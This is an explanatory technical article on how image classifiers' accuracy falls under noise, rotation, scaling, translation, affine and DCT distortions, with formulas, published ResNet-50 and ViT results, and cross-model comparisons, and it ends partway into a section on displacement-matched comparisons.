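# How image classifiers lose accuracy under noise, geometric distortion and frequency-based distortion

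## What are the six distortions, and what is a severity curve?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and picks, from a fixed list, the name of the thing it shows. Modern classifiers learn from large collections of labelled photographs, and they work well as long as new photographs resemble the old ones. They make more mistakes when someone adds grain to a photograph, tilts it, shrinks it, slides it sideways or bends it a little. The number of extra mistakes depends on the kind of distortion and how strong it is.

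The six kinds of distortion are Gaussian noise, rotation, scaling (a change of size), translation (a shift), general affine maps, and distortions built from cosine waves using the discrete cosine transform (DCT). A distortion family is the set of all distortions of one kind, which differ only in their parameters. The severity of a distortion is its strength, measured in the units of its parameter: degrees for rotation, noise level for noise, and fraction of the image width for translation.

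### Images, classifiers and test sets

A digital image is a grid of numbers. For example, CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels. On the dataset's web page, Krizhevsky describes each picture as a row of 3,072 numbers, with 1,024 for the red brightness of the pixels, then 1,024 for green and 1,024 for blue. Each number takes one byte, so it lies between 0 and 255, and most researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1.

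A classifier turns this grid into one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which this prediction is correct. Here, a "point" means one percentage point of accuracy.

Most measurements of these distortions use one of three datasets. MNIST holds handwritten digits, white on black, in greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has ten classes (airplane, cat, truck and so on), with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. ImageNet became the standard test through a yearly competition, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. The version in common use has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, according to *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026). The organisers never released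 the test labels, so nearly all researchers report accuracy on the validation images instead. ImageNet photographs come in many sizes, and the standard preparation, as *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification* (2022) describes it, resizes each one until its short edge is 256 pixels and then cuts out the central square of 224 by 224 pixels.

ImageNet's labels limit what top-1 accuracy can measure. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, estimate that 15 to 21 per cent of the validation images show objects from more than one class, though each image has only one accepted label. One image labelled "computer mouse" also contains objects from at least 11 other ImageNet classes, including a keyboard and a monitor. A classifier that answers "keyboard" is marked wrong. Some of the error on clean images therefore comes from the labelling,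 and a distortion that pushes the mouse out of the frame can turn a correct answer into an error even if the classifier still recognises the other objects.

Most of the experiments use two classifier designs, the convolutional network and the vision transformer. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, often 3 by 3, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position, using the same weights everywhere. It repeats this over many layers while shrinking the grid of results, so that later layers respond to larger regions of the image. The usual example is ResNet-50, which has 50 layers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224-by-224-pixel image yields 196 of them. It turns each patch into a list of numbers and compares the patches through a mechanism called attention, which "mixes all positions at once" (Cohen and Gilmore,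 2026, *ConwayNet*).

### Gaussian noise changes the numbers in place

Additive Gaussian noise leaves every pixel where it is and changes its brightness by a random amount. With brightness on the 0 to 1 scale, the noisy image is

I′ = clip(I + σε),

where ε is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution for every number in the grid, σ is the standard deviation that sets the severity, and clip replaces anything below 0 by 0 and anything above 1 by 1. At σ = 0.1 about two thirds of the draws change a number by less than 0.1, or 25 steps on the byte scale. Cohen and Gilmore follow this procedure and then round the result back to 8 bits. Their scale has nine levels of severity, and the first five are those of the common-corruptions benchmark, whose ImageNet version goes by the name ImageNet-C.

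Clipping reduces the noise below the level set by σ. A black pixel cannot get darker, so the negative half of the noise draws has no effect on it. In MNIST images, most pixels are black background and are affected this way.

Papers also label noise levels differently, so the labels need careful reading. Maheshwari (2022), in *Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations*, tested four ImageNet classifiers under noise, rotation, translation and scaling. The tables label one noise setting "variance = 0.2*255", but the text describes a standard deviation that varies between 0 and 0.2 × 255, which is 51 on the byte scale. If 51 is the variance, the standard deviation is about 7, or σ ≈ 0.03 on a 0–1 scale, which is faint grain. If 51 is a fixed standard deviation, σ is 0.2. If the software draws σ evenly from the range for each image, the typical σ is about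 0.1. The text supports this last reading, and the accuracy losses are far too large for the first.

### Rotation, scaling, translation and affine maps move pixels

A geometric distortion relocates brightness values and, apart from a side effect discussed below, leaves them as they were. The rule for the relocation is a displacement field v, which gives each pixel position p a distance and a direction. Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2021), in *DeformRS*, a work on guaranteeing predictions under deformation, write all the geometric families in this one form:

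T(p) = p + v(p).

For each pixel position p in the new image, the computer copies the brightness at T(p) in the old image. Working backwards from the new image ensures that every pixel in it gets a value. It also means that the picture content moves in the opposite direction to the shift from p to T(p), so if T(p) lies to the right of p, the content moves left.

Let x and y be a pixel's horizontal and vertical distances from the centre of the image. The families differ only in the formula for v.

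| Family | Horizontal displacement | Vertical displacement | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | t₁ | t₂ | 2 |
| Rotation by θ | x(cos θ − 1) − y sin θ | x sin θ + y(cos θ − 1) | 1 |
| Scaling by α | (α − 1)x | (α − 1)y | 1 |
| Affine map | ax + by + e | cx + dy + f | 6 |
| DCT warp | k² cosine waves | k² cosine waves | 2k² |

For a rotation of 10 degrees, the cosine is 0.985 and the sine is 0.174. At a pixel 100 pixels to the right of the centre, where x = 100 and y = 0, the horizontal displacement is 100 × (0.985 − 1), about −1.5 pixels, and the vertical displacement is 100 × 0.174, about 17.4 pixels. The new pixel at (100, 0) therefore takes its brightness from the old image at roughly (98.5, 17.4).

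No pixel sits at that spot, so the usual method is bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels in which nearer ones count for more. Here the weights are 33 per cent for (98, 17), 30.5 per cent for (99, 17), 19 per cent for (98, 18) and 17.5 per cent for (99, 18).

A rotation moves each pixel in proportion to its distance from the centre. Rotating a 224×224 image by 10 degrees moves a pixel 10 pixels from the centre by 1.7 pixels, and a corner pixel by almost 28. A translation moves every pixel by the same amount.

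Papers define the scaling factor in opposite ways. In the formula above, α = 2 means that each pixel in the new image is taken from a position twice as far from the centre, so more of the scene fits into the frame and everything appears at half size. Alfarra and colleagues therefore call α > 1 a zoom-out. Maheshwari's factor is the size of the picture after scaling relative to its original size, so the same operation has a factor of 0.5.

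The affine map contains the other three as special cases. Setting a, b, c and d to zero leaves a translation by (e, f). Setting a = d = α − 1 and the rest to zero gives scaling, and a = d = cos θ − 1, b = −sin θ, c = sin θ gives rotation. A nonzero b alone gives a shear, which slides each row sideways in proportion to its height and turns a square into a parallelogram. Applying several affine maps in sequence gives another affine map. For example, a shear of strength s followed by a rotation by θ has a = cos θ − 1, b = s cos θ − sin θ, c = sin θ and d = s sin θ + cos θ − 1. Affine maps keep straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel.

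Image sizes differ between datasets, so Alfarra and colleagues rescale each image's coordinates to run from −1 to 1 in both directions. A shift of 0.3 in these units is 15 per cent of the image's width, or 4.2 pixels on MNIST, 4.8 on CIFAR-10 and 33.6 on a 224-pixel ImageNet image.

### The two meanings of a DCT distortion

The discrete cosine transform rewrites a grid of numbers as a sum of cosine waves of rising frequency. JPEG compression relies on it, since a few slow waves capture most of what matters in a typical photograph. For a grid X of d by d numbers, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, define the coefficients as

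V(j₁, j₂) = N(j₁) N(j₂) Σ Σ X(i₁, i₂) cos[π(i₁ + ½)j₁/d] cos[π(i₂ + ½)j₂/d],

where both sums run from 0 to d − 1. The factor N(j) is √(1/d) for j = 0 and √(2/d) otherwise. Each coefficient measures how much of one particular wave the grid contains. The wave with j = 0 is constant, the wave with j = 1 goes through half a cycle from one edge to the other, and higher values of j give faster waves. The inverse transform adds the waves up again and recovers the grid exactly.

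A pixel-value DCT perturbation changes an image's brightness values by computing the coefficients, altering some of them and transforming back. On a 224-pixel image, adding 22.4 to V(0, 0) brightens every pixel by 0.1. Altering V(1, 0) lightens one side of the picture and darkens the opposite side. The factors N keep the total squared size of a change the same before and after the transform, so adding independent Gaussian noise of equal strength to every coefficient is equivalent to adding Gaussian noise to every pixel. The perturbation differs from Gaussian pixel noise only when it favours some frequencies over others. Guo and colleagues, who studied images altered on purpose to fool a classifier, restrict the change to a low-frequency corner of the coefficient grid. Keeping an eighth of the frequencies in each direction reduces the count of numbers needed to describe a change to a colour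 image from 150,528 to 2,352.

The other use leaves the brightness alone and builds a displacement field, which has one grid of numbers for the pixels' horizontal displacements and another for the vertical ones. Each grid is the inverse transform of a set of coefficients that are zero outside a k by k low-frequency window. The resulting field is smooth, and moving the pixels along it produces a DCT warp. The field has 2k² parameters, whereas a completely free displacement field on a 224 by 224 image would have 100,352.

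Alfarra and colleagues set k = 2 in all their DCT experiments, which leaves eight parameters. In coordinates from −1 to 1 the horizontal displacement then has the form

A + B sin(πx/2) + C sin(πy/2) + D sin(πx/2) sin(πy/2),

and the vertical displacement has the same form with four numbers of its own. (The sines are the half-cycle cosines, measured from the centre instead of the edge.) The constant A is a translation. Near the centre the terms in B and C are almost straight lines, so the warp there looks much like an affine map, with a small twist from D. Towards the edges the sines flatten and the resemblance ends. A DCT warp can approximate a rotation over part of the picture but cannot reproduce one exactly.

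Applied to brightness, the same eight coefficients would add soft patches of light and shade without moving the outlines in the picture. Used as a warp, they would bend the outlines, as if the photograph were printed on rubber and stretched. When a list of distortions includes "DCT" alongside rotation, scaling and affine maps, as in *DeformRS*, the term refers to the warp.

### What else a geometric test changes

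A rotation test usually also tests blur, because interpolation makes each new pixel an average of up to four old ones. In the worst case, bilinear interpolation turns a pattern of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, into uniform grey when the pattern is shifted by half a pixel. Shifts by whole pixels and quarter turns of a square image cause no blur. When an image is shrunk to half size, neighbouring pixels in the new image are sampled from points two pixels apart in the old one, so fine texture vanishes or turns into false patterns unless the software smooths the image first.

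Near the edge, T(p) often falls outside the old image, where there is nothing to copy. The software has to fill the gap with something, such as black, repeated edge pixels or a mirror image. When a square image is rotated by θ about its centre, it still covers a fraction 2/(1 + sin θ + cos θ) of the frame. The empty corners take up 7 per cent of the frame at 10 degrees and 17 per cent at 45 degrees, and they disappear at 90. Shifting the image by half its width leaves half the frame empty, and shrinking it to half its width and height leaves three quarters empty.

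A rotation or shift also pushes part of the picture out of the frame, equal in area to the blank space it creates. Zooming in creates no blank border, but at a factor of 1.75 only a third of the original area remains in view.

The amount of filler in the image depends on whether the experimenter distorts or crops first. Distorting the 256-pixel image and then cropping it to the central 224 pixels leaves a margin of 16 pixels on each side, so shifts of up to 7 per cent of the width and rotations of up to almost 9 degrees bring in real picture instead of filler. Cropping first leaves no margin. Two papers can therefore both report accuracy "at 10 degrees" for images with different amounts of filler.

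### Invariance, equivariance and the severity curve

A classifier f is invariant to a family of distortions if transforming the input with any member of the family leaves its output unchanged: f(T(I)) = f(I) for every image I and every T in the family. A classifier that recognises cats should be close to invariant under small shifts. The features g inside a network are equivariant if transforming the input changes them in a predictable way: g(T(I)) = T′(g(I)) for some known transformation T′. The standard example is a single convolutional layer that visits every position. If the image moves three pixels to the right, so does the layer's output, except near the borders, because the layer uses the same weights at every position. The output of an equivariant layer therefore keeps the information about where things are, which an invariant output discards.

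A severity curve plots top-1 accuracy against severity for one model and one distortion family. For n test images Iᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, its height at severity s is

A(s) = (number of images with f(Tₛ(Iᵢ)) = yᵢ) / n.

The curve starts at s = 0 with the accuracy on clean images. Random guessing scores 0.1 per cent on ImageNet and 10 per cent on CIFAR-10, and a distortion that destroys all useful information lowers accuracy to about that level. Maheshwari measured 76.1 per cent for ResNet-50 on clean ImageNet images and 74.5 per cent on images rotated 10 degrees in either direction, so the rotation curve at 10 degrees is 1.6 percentage points below its starting value.

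Accuracy and invariance are different quantities. A classifier that labels every image "cat" is perfectly invariant but nearly always wrong. A distortion can also change many predictions without changing accuracy, if it corrects as many errors as it introduces.

One number specifies a rotation or a scaling. A shift has a size and a direction, an affine map has six parameters, and a DCT warp with k = 2 has eight. To draw a curve for these families, the experimenter needs a rule for choosing the parameters, such as drawing them all at random with a common spread and averaging the accuracy over the draws. The curve then depends on the rule as well as the model. Searching for the most damaging parameters within the same limits, for example, gives a lower curve for the same model.

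### The usual training recipe

Most recipes train the network on randomly altered copies of the images, a practice called augmentation. The main augmentation for ImageNet is the random resized crop. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) describes how the software draws a random area and aspect ratio (the ratio of width to height), cuts a rectangle of that area and shape from a random place in the photograph, and resizes it, typically to 224 by 224 pixels. By default, PyTorch, a widely used software library, allows areas from 8 to 100 per cent of the original and aspect ratios from 3/4 to 4/3. A crop of 8 per cent of the area magnifies its content about three and a half times in each direction compared with a crop of the whole photograph.

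The other ingredient is the left-right flip, which mirrors the image at random, usually half the time. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls it one of the earliest and most widely used forms of augmentation.

An older training method varied the images less. *Some Improvements on Deep Convolutional Neural Network Based Image Classification* (2013) describes an earlier ImageNet system trained on 224-pixel squares cut at random positions from 256-pixel images, with flips and altered lighting. Objects in these crops shifted by at most 16 pixels horizontally or vertically from their position in the central crop, and their size did not change.

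Random resized crops and flips thus include shifts, changes of size and mild stretching, but no rotation, shear, smooth warping or added noise. The experiments in *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification* also use RandAugment, which applies operations from a set that includes rotations and shears. Cohen and Gilmore train their CIFAR-10 network with crops, flips and AugMix, which blends several altered copies of a picture but adds no pixel noise.

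## How fast does accuracy fall for each distortion on standard models?

Maheshwari tested four of the six distortion families, Gaussian noise, rotation, translation and scaling, on the same classifiers. These were ResNet-50, the deeper ResNet-152, and two vision transformers with 16-pixel patches, ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/16. Maheshwari used their existing ImageNet weights without retraining. At each setting of each distortion, he altered all 50,000 validation images and recorded top-1 and top-5 accuracy. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest scores. On clean images, the two ResNets came within 0.005 points of the accuracy that PyTorch publishes for them, so the basic preparation of the images was sound.

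At this sample size, differences of one or two tenths of a point mean little. ViT-L/16, for instance, scored 0.19 points higher on pictures shifted down by 2 per cent of their height than on the originals.

### What the noise setting means

Maheshwari's results rule out a fresh draw of the noise level (σ) for each image, although the wording of the text suggests one. If the software had drawn σ evenly between 0 and the stated maximum, half the images at the setting "1*255" would have had noise no stronger than 0.5 × 255. As a group, those images would have matched the test at "0.5*255", where ResNet-50 classified 12.9 per cent correctly, so its accuracy at "1*255" would have been at least half of that, 6.4 per cent. It was 1.4 per cent. The other three models also scored far below half their accuracy at "0.5*255".

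The size of the losses already rules out a literal variance, and the software also points to a standard deviation. The experiment used imgaug, a Python library for altering images, whose noise function takes a standard deviation and uses a single number unchanged. Its documentation writes the distribution as N(0, 0.1*255), with the standard deviation where statisticians often put the variance, which may explain why the value was labeled a variance.

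The number in the tables is therefore best read as a fixed standard deviation, so "0.2*255" means σ = 0.2. It is unclear whether the noise was the same in all three colours. By default, imgaug adds the same random value to the red, green and blue of a pixel, which produces grey grain, and Maheshwari does not mention changing this. If each colour gets its own random value, the three values partly cancel, and the pixel's average brightness changes only 58 per cent as much (a factor of 1/√3). Two studies that use the same σ can therefore change pixel brightness by different amounts.

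### The four curves of ResNet-50

ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy is 76.1 per cent without distortion. The table gives its top-1 accuracy, in per cent, at each severity. The shift results are averaged over right, left, up and down. The rotation results are averaged over both directions, except at 5 degrees, where Maheshwari reports only one. A size factor of 0.5 halves both height and width.

| Noise σ | Accuracy | Rotation | Accuracy | Shift | Accuracy | Size factor | Accuracy |
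|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 73.2 | 5° | 75.5 | 2% | 75.8 | 0.9 | 75.5 |
| 0.1 | 68.2 | 10° | 74.5 | 5% | 75.7 | 0.8 | 74.2 |
| 0.2 | 52.9 | 25° | 69.4 | 10% | 75.1 | 0.7 | 72.1 |
| 0.3 | 35.6 | 45° | 61.0 | 15% | 74.3 | 0.6 | 67.5 |
| 0.4 | 21.9 | | | 20% | 72.8 | 0.5 | 59.5 |
| 0.5 | 12.9 | | | 25% | 70.8 | 0.4 | 45.7 |
| 1.0 | 1.4 | | | 35% | 64.6 | 0.3 | 25.1 |
| | | | | 50% | 47.9 | 0.2 | 4.7 |

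Translation barely reduces accuracy at first. Shifting the image by 5 per cent of the frame lowers accuracy by 0.4 points, but between 35 and 50 per cent, each further per cent of shift lowers it by about 1.1 points, some fourteen times the initial rate. The set-up may partly explain the slow initial decline. Maheshwari does not state whether the images were shifted before or after being cropped to 224 pixels. If they were shifted first, the margin around the crop would have filled the gap left by a small shift with real image content.

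Accuracy falls more steadily under rotation. ResNet-50 loses 0.16 percentage points per degree over the first 10 degrees, 0.34 over the next 15, and 0.42 between 25 and 45 degrees. Beyond 45 degrees the average rate drops, and accuracy is about 50 per cent at 90 degrees.

Shrinking an image reduces accuracy slightly at first, then steeply. Accuracy falls by 1.9 points at 80 per cent of the original size and by 16.6 points at half size. It drops 41 points between 40 and 20 per cent, and at 20 per cent the photograph fills only 4 per cent of the frame. Enlarging reduces accuracy much less over the range tested. ResNet-50 loses 4.8 points at 1.5 times the original size and 8.0 at 1.75 times, the largest factor in the experiment.

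Noise already lowers accuracy by 2.9 points at the weakest setting and by 7.9 points at σ = 0.1. Accuracy falls fastest between σ = 0.2 and σ = 0.3, where it drops 17 points, and then levels off because little accuracy remains.

A fixed loss makes the curves easier to compare. Ten points is an arbitrary but convenient mark, and for ResNet-50 it means an accuracy of 66.1 per cent. No setting lands exactly there, so the threshold has to come from a straight line between the two nearest settings. For rotation, accuracy is 69.4 per cent at 25 degrees and 61.0 at 45, a fall of 8.4 points over 20 degrees. Getting from 69.4 down to 66.1 uses up 3.3 of those points, or about 8 degrees, which puts the threshold at 33 degrees. The same calculation for other losses and families gives:

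| Distortion | 5 points lost | 10 points lost | 15 points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (σ) | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Rotation | 20° | 33° | 45° |
| Shift (share of width or height) | 24% | 33% | 38% |
| Shrinking (size factor) | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The true thresholds are probably slightly further out, because the accuracy curves bend downwards through most of these gaps and a straight line runs below them. Enlarging the image never lowers accuracy by 10 points.

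The rows show how sharply each curve bends, but the columns do not rank the families, because a noise level of 0.11 and an angle of 33 degrees have no common unit. If accuracy fell in a straight line from the start, losing 15 points would take three times the severity that loses 5. Rotation comes nearest, at 2.2 times the angle, followed by noise at 2.1 times the σ. The factor is only 1.6 for translation and 1.5 for shrinking, measured by the reduction in the picture's height and width. Extending a straight line from results at shifts of 10 and 20 per cent will therefore give a badly wrong estimate for 40 per cent. The same method is less inaccurate for rotation, at least up to 45 degrees.

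Top-5 accuracy indicates how close a model's errors are to being right. When ResNet-50's first choice is wrong, the correct class is still among its top five in 70 per cent of cases on clean images and 55 per cent on images rotated by 45 degrees. The figure falls to 16 per cent under noise at σ = 0.5 and to 7 per cent for images shrunk to a fifth of their size. Many errors under moderate distortion are therefore near misses, but most errors under heavy noise or extreme shrinking leave the correct class outside the top five.

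When Maheshwari covered a quarter of each image with a rectangle half its height and half its width, ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 9.7 points. Shifting the image by a quarter of its width removes the same area but lowers accuracy by about half as much. ImageNet objects are mostly near the centre, as Maheshwari notes, so a shift of this size mainly removes background.

### Sharp failures behind a smooth average

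These curves are averages over 1,000 classes, and a single class can behave differently. Bunne, Rahmann and Wolf (*Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2018) tested two standard ImageNet networks, AlexNet and a ResNet, one class at a time, with increasing noise, rotation, zoom and translation. They rescaled the scores of the leading classes to add up to one and tracked their averages. Both networks' predictions stayed the same until the distortion reached a threshold, then changed. The threshold depended on both the class and the type of distortion. Under rotation, the score for "orange" stayed constant at every angle, while the score for objects with a mirror axis fell and then recovered as the angle approached 180 degrees.

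The idea of a failure point makes the link between single images and the average more exact. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, define it as the smallest severity at which a classifier gets a given image wrong. If no image changed back to a correct answer at a higher severity, and no image started wrong and became right, the severity curve would be

A(s) = A(0) × (share of initially correct images whose failure point lies above s).

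The slope of the curve at a given severity would then show how many images start to fail there. On this reading, the translation curve starts flat because few images start to fail at shifts below 10 per cent, and accuracy collapses under shrinking because a great many start to fail between scale factors of 0.5 and 0.2.

Distorting an image sometimes turns a classifier's wrong answer into a right one, which offsets part of the loss in accuracy. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on 19 alterations, including coloured overlays, replaced backgrounds and common corruptions. It calculated the share of correctly classified images that the models got wrong after alteration, both by following each image and by comparing accuracy before and after. The estimate from accuracy alone was too low by 3.1 percentage points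 on average, because it missed losses that were offset by newly correct answers. A severity curve also uses only accuracy, so it understates how many answers a distortion changes.

### Where the other three models differ

The severity at which each model loses 10 points from its own clean accuracy, again by straight-line interpolation from Maheshwari's tables, is:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Noise (σ) | Rotation | Shift | Shrinking |
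|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 0.11 | 33° | 33% | 0.58 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 0.14 | 38° | 34% | 0.56 |
| ViT-B/16 | 76.6 | 0.16 | 31° | 33% | 0.60 |
| ViT-L/16 | 78.1 | 0.19 | 37° | 35% | 0.58 |

The values in the shift and shrinking columns barely differ between models. When pictures are moved by half the frame, all four models lose between 26 and 28 points. This agreement is a little surprising, because convolutional networks and transformers process position in very different ways. It suggests that for large shifts, the missing part of the picture matters more than the design of the network.

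The models' accuracies diverge under noise. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 can be compared fairly because their clean accuracies differ by less than half a point. ViT-B/16 leads by 2 points at σ = 0.05 and by 10 points at σ = 0.2. At σ = 0.5, it scores 32.4 per cent and ResNet-50 scores 12.9 per cent. The two larger models, which also have similar clean accuracies, show the same pattern: at σ = 0.5, ViT-L/16 scores 41.0 per cent and ResNet-152 scores 22.2 per cent. Even at σ = 1, where the standard deviation of the noise equals the full brightness range, ViT-L/16 scores 10.5 per cent, about a hundred times the rate of random guessing.

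The transformers have no such advantage under rotation. At 45 degrees, ViT-B/16 loses 16.7 points and ResNet-50 loses 15.1, and the larger pair shows a similar gap in the same direction. The transformers again have a modest advantage when images are enlarged. At 1.75 times the original size, ViT-B/16 loses 5.3 points and ResNet-50 loses 8.0.

The ranking of models can also reverse within one family of distortions as severity increases. ResNet-152 beats ViT-B/16 by 1.7 points on clean images and still leads at σ = 0.1, but ViT-B/16 overtakes it at about σ = 0.12 and is 10 points ahead at σ = 0.5. Dünkel and colleagues saw the same kind of reversal among more than 40 classifiers, using generated photographs in which the weather or artistic style changed gradually. The top model on a benchmark that reports a single severity can therefore change if that severity is raised slightly.

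Maheshwari's experiment cannot show whether the transformer design caused the results under noise, because it used whatever weights were available and did not match the training of the two designs. CLIP, a family of OpenAI models trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, provides better evidence because it has both convolutional and transformer versions. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied nine common edits to images, including Gaussian noise, each at five evenly spaced strengths. It then measured how far the edits moved the embedding, which is the list of numbers that the network computes for an image. Its main measure is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of all the altered versions of one image. Between models of similar size, the transformer had the smaller radius for every edit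 on all three datasets. Because the training method was the same for both, the design probably does contribute, but the radius does not directly measure how many points of accuracy the design adds.

Training data can matter as much as model design. Zimmerli and colleagues compared four CLIP-type models that share the ViT-L/14 transformer design but were trained on different images. They tested the models on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of common image corruptions, and pooled the results for 19 corruptions at each of five severities. At the lowest severity, the models misclassified between 5.4 and 10.4 per cent of the images they had previously classified correctly. At the highest, the best model misclassified 29.6 per cent and the worst 51.6 per cent. This 22-point spread is larger than the gap between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 at any noise level Maheshwari tested, although the comparison is between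 pooled corruptions and pure noise.

### Do newer classifiers show the same pattern?

The four models date from between 2015 and 2021, and classifiers have improved a lot since. Of the more recent experiments that test some of the same distortions, the most useful for geometric ones is *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026), which studies a training method meant to keep a network's attention on the same object after the image moves. As baselines, it reports results for two classifiers trained without the method: a ResNet-50 with a higher clean accuracy than Maheshwari's, and ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network from 2022 that borrows ideas from transformers. It gives one average per distortion instead of a curve.

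| Test | ResNet-50 | Loss | ConvNeXt-B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 80.3 | | 83.8 | |
| Rotation by 15, 30 and 45 degrees, both ways | 67.7 | 12.7 | 75.4 | 8.4 |
| Shifted crops | 72.6 | 7.8 | 78.1 | 5.7 |
| Shrinking to 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 | 75.8 | 4.5 | 78.9 | 4.9 |
| Corner warps | 77.8 | 2.5 | 80.0 | 3.7 |

Both models lose the most accuracy to rotation, and the four tests rank in the same order for both. Maheshwari's older ResNet-50 also loses more to rotation than to shrinking, about 9.1 points versus 7.8 when its curve is averaged over the same angles and sizes.

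The newer ResNet-50 is 4 points more accurate than the older one on clean images and more than 7 points more accurate on shrunken images (75.8 per cent against 68.3), but the two are nearly level on rotated images (67.7 and 67.1). The changes that improved the newer weights seem to have helped a lot with shrunken images and hardly at all with rotated ones. The experiments may have filled blank areas differently, so the exact differences are uncertain, but filler alone is unlikely to explain such an uneven gap.

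The accuracy loss in the row for shifted crops reflects both a shift and an enlargement, so it is not directly comparable with a point on the earlier translation curve. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* enlarges each image until its short edge is 336 pixels, then cuts ten 224-pixel squares from it. Objects therefore appear about 1.3 times as large as in the standard preparation, and the crops contain no filler.

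For the large general-purpose models, most of the evidence on geometric distortion comes from their internal features. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compares the features of an image with those of its rotated copy in DINOv2, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, and CLIP and SigLIP, which are both trained on images and captions. Similarity falls as the angle grows in all four models, most steeply in DINOv2, a Meta model trained on 142 million unlabeled images. This doesn't necessarily mean that DINOv2 makes more errors on rotated images. Features that record an object's orientation change when the object turns, and a classifier built on them can learn to ignore that change.

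*What DINO saw* (2026) tests frozen DINOv2 features on segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel, scored from 0 to 1 by the overlap between predicted and true regions. Shifting the image sideways, with pixels that leave one edge re-entering at the other, lowers the score only from 0.762 to 0.760. After a 90-degree rotation, the score is 0.456. The wrap-around shift keeps the whole picture, so its small effect supports the suspicion that lost content causes much of the accuracy loss in ordinary translation tests.

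Newer models do well on corruptions in general. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest overall loss of the 36 models compared by Zimmerli and colleagues. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an ImageNet-C error score of 19.6 for DINOv2's successor, against 30.0 for SigLIP 2 (lower is better). These scores combine noise with blur, weather effects and compression, so they do not show how either model's accuracy falls as noise increases.

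The pattern therefore holds as far as anyone has tested it. Rotation still lowers ConvNeXt-B's accuracy more than shrinking does at the strengths used, and shifts that lose no image content still reduce DINOv2's accuracy very little. None of these experiments compares noise with geometric distortions at rising severity, in points of accuracy, on a classifier from the last few years. Noise may well have become the milder problem for the largest models, given how far ViT-L/16 was already ahead of ResNet-50.

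### The two families without a matching curve

No published study appears to test all six families of distortion on one untreated classifier. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) comes fairly close. It tests CLIP models on distortions that include Gaussian noise, rotation, perspective change, grid distortion and elastic deformation. But it combines the results into error scores for different areas of application, and severity curves for each distortion can't be recovered from those scores.

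The four corner warps in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* imitate a change of viewpoint, in which parallel lines can converge. The paper calls them "affine", but an affine map turns a square into a parallelogram, whose two pairs of opposite corners have equal coordinate sums. The first warp sends the corners of the image, in order around the edge, to (56, 56), (195, 28), (223, 223) and (28, 195), so one pair of opposite corners adds up to (279, 279) and the other to (223, 223). The other three warps fail the same check. The small accuracy loss under these four warps is therefore no guide to the loss under a shear or a general affine map.

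Alfarra and colleagues tested true affine maps and DCT warps, measuring the severity of each by the length of its parameter vector, which is √(a² + b² + c² + d² + e² + f²) for an affine map and the corresponding root of summed squares for the cosine coefficients. They first trained their networks on deformed images, which made the networks more tolerant. They also report certified accuracy, the share of images guaranteed to be classified correctly under every deformation up to a given size. This measure excludes an image if even one deformation within the limit might cause the network to misclassify it. Affine and DCT curves have to come from experiments like this one, which use different networks and often much smaller images, so they are not directly comparable with the ResNet-50 results.

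## Which distortion is steepest once strengths are made comparable?

A 10-degree rotation lowers ResNet-50's accuracy less than noise of σ = 0.1 does, but a 45-degree rotation lowers it more than noise of σ = 0.05 does. Without a common unit of strength, the choice of settings determines which distortion appears more harmful.

Comparing two distortions fairly requires setting them to equal strength on a common measure before comparing the accuracy lost. Possible measures include how far pixels move, the Euclidean distance between the original and distorted images, image-similarity formulas, and how much trouble people have with the distorted image. These measures give different rankings, and some do not apply to every family of distortion.

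### Average pixel displacement

Displacement is a suitable measure of strength for geometric distortions. A rotation by θ moves a point at distance r from the centre by 2r sin(θ/2), scaling the image by a factor of s moves it by |s − 1|r, and a shift moves every point by the same distance. The root-mean-square displacement, which is the square root of the average squared distance over the image, gives one number for each distortion.

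On a 224-pixel-square image, positions run evenly from −112 to 112 in each direction. The mean squared distance from the centre is 224²/12 horizontally and the same vertically, so the root-mean-square distance is 224/√6, or about 91 pixels. Rotating the image by 25 degrees therefore moves its points by a root-mean-square distance of 2 × 91 × sin 12.5°, or about 40 pixels. Shifting it by 18 per cent of its width moves them about as far, as does scaling it to 0.57 or 1.43 times its original size.

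The table shows the points of accuracy lost at three matched displacements, with the setting that produces each displacement in brackets. The losses were calculated from Maheshwari's published ResNet-50 results by linear interpolation between the tested settings, not measured in a separate experiment.

| Displacement | Rotation | Shrinking | Enlarging | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 1.6 (10°) | 1.6 (0.83) | 1.3 (1.17) | 0.7 (7%) |
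| 40 pixels | 6.7 (25°) | 11.3 (0.57) | 3.9 (1.43) | 2.7 (18%) |
| 70 pixels | 15.1 (45°) | 64 (0.23) | 8.2 (1.77) | 9.2 (31%) |

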